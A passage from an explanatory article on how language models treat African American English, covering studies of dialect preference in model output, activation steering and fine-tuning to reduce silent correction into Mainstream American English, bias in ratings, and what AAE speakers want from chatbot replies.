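The preference for MAE was strongest in all six models when the tweet contained a feature that the researchers classed as syntactic, mostly negative concord. Markers such as "done" before a verb also had a fairly strong effect, and habitual "be" had a smaller one. The researchers compared different tweets rather than adding one feature at a time, so tweets with negative concord may also have differed in other ways.

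Results were less consistent when the models chose between two written continuations. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 40% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about half the time and Gemma 3 63%. But Gemma 3 chose it only 43% of the time on another sample from the same collection, so its apparent preference for AAE may not be reliable.

De Timmerman and colleagues tested longer conversations. They gave models five turns from each of 100 CORAAL excerpts and a one-line summary of what the next speaker would say, then asked the models to write that turn. The prompt didn't mention dialect. They generated 5,000 turns for each model setting and looked for five AAE features in them with Masis and colleagues' classifier.

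| Writer of the turn | Turns with at least one feature |
|---|---|
| The original speakers | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 5.0% |

The features came in bursts. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, produced none at all in 61 of the 100 conversations, despite 50 attempts at each.

The human figure comes from only 100 turns, and its 95% interval is about 8% to 22%. The classifier also missed about 30% of real cases in the earlier labelling test. Its training sentences drew on CORAAL, so it may recognise features more easily in human speech than in model-written text, which would exaggerate the gap between the two. If it instead missed the same share in every row, the ratios between rows would not change.

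Gemini with reasoning wrote the least AAE, although it was the best at labelling AAE features, so a model can evidently recognise a variety without using it. Whether it should write in AAE depends on the task. In this test, the model was writing the words of a person in a recorded AAE conversation, so writing in MAE could misrepresent that person. A chatbot answering in its own voice doesn't have this reason to write in AAE.

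### Changing how a model responds

The most direct remedy so far is activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The method in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* has three steps. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of tweets through each model, subtracted the MAE numbers from the AAE numbers at each layer, and averaged the differences. This gives a direction in which AAE text moves the model. Next, they disrupted the AAE words in other tweets and restored one layer at a time, to find the four layers where restoration did most to move the model towards AAE continuations. Finally, they added some of the AAE direction at those layers whenever the model ran:

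new numbers = old numbers + strength × layer weight × AAE direction

The researchers compared steering, which doesn't require retraining the model, with fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect. The table shows how often each model chose an AAE continuation after an AAE opening.

| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
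| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering beat fine-tuning on every model. It barely changed the models' choices after MAE openings, though it made Phi-3 noticeably worse at predicting MAE text. Three native speakers of AAE compared steered and original continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the original 10% of the time. The raters belonged to the research team, so independent raters should repeat the test.

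Steering also made sentiment labels more consistent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of tweets with the same label in both dialects rose from 51% to 65%. The tests didn't cover judgments of a writer's intelligence or employability. Steering moves a model towards the state that AAE text produces, so it could strengthen the associations that Hofmann and colleagues found. Anyone who uses it should run a matched-guise test before and after.

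Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove those associations from Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it to give the AAE version of each tweet the same rating it had given the MAE version. The gap shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but results were inconsistent when it rated them side by side. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports larger gaps for both. The experiment shows that the method can change ratings, but not that a company could rely on it for screening applicants.

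Prompt instructions are easier to try. Kondapally and colleagues found that asking for fair ratings often reduced the gap, sometimes by more than fine-tuning did, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) found that models asked to write in the user's dialect understood the input less well and stereotyped more.

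### What speakers want from a reply

Some AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to sound like them, according to two studies cited by De Timmerman and colleagues. Finch and colleagues found that AAE speakers rated text chatbots less favourably as the density of AAE features in the replies rose. Basoah and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, found that AI writing tools alienated African American users both by failing to recognise AAE and by trying to imitate it.

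This is compatible with the native speakers' preference for steered text, because they were judging how well a continuation fitted a tweet that someone had begun in AAE. A program that finishes a person's sentence is writing on that person's behalf, so switching to MAE changes their voice. But a chatbot is talking to the user, and imitating them can come across as mockery.

People may also want different things at different times. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a 2025 study by Sandoval and colleagues in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues object to making speakers ask for accommodation, because that puts the burden on people the systems already serve badly. Their objection is strongest when applied to understanding AAE, which no user should have to ask a model to do. For the style of replies, an optional setting seems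 safer than letting the model guess, given how users have reacted to imitation.

Developers can test understanding and style separately. For understanding, they can ask the same questions in both varieties and compare the share of correct answers, whatever variety the model replies in. For style, they can show AAE speakers replies that have equally good content but different amounts of AAE, and ask which they would want in a given setting. Using more AAE is an improvement only where those speakers prefer it.
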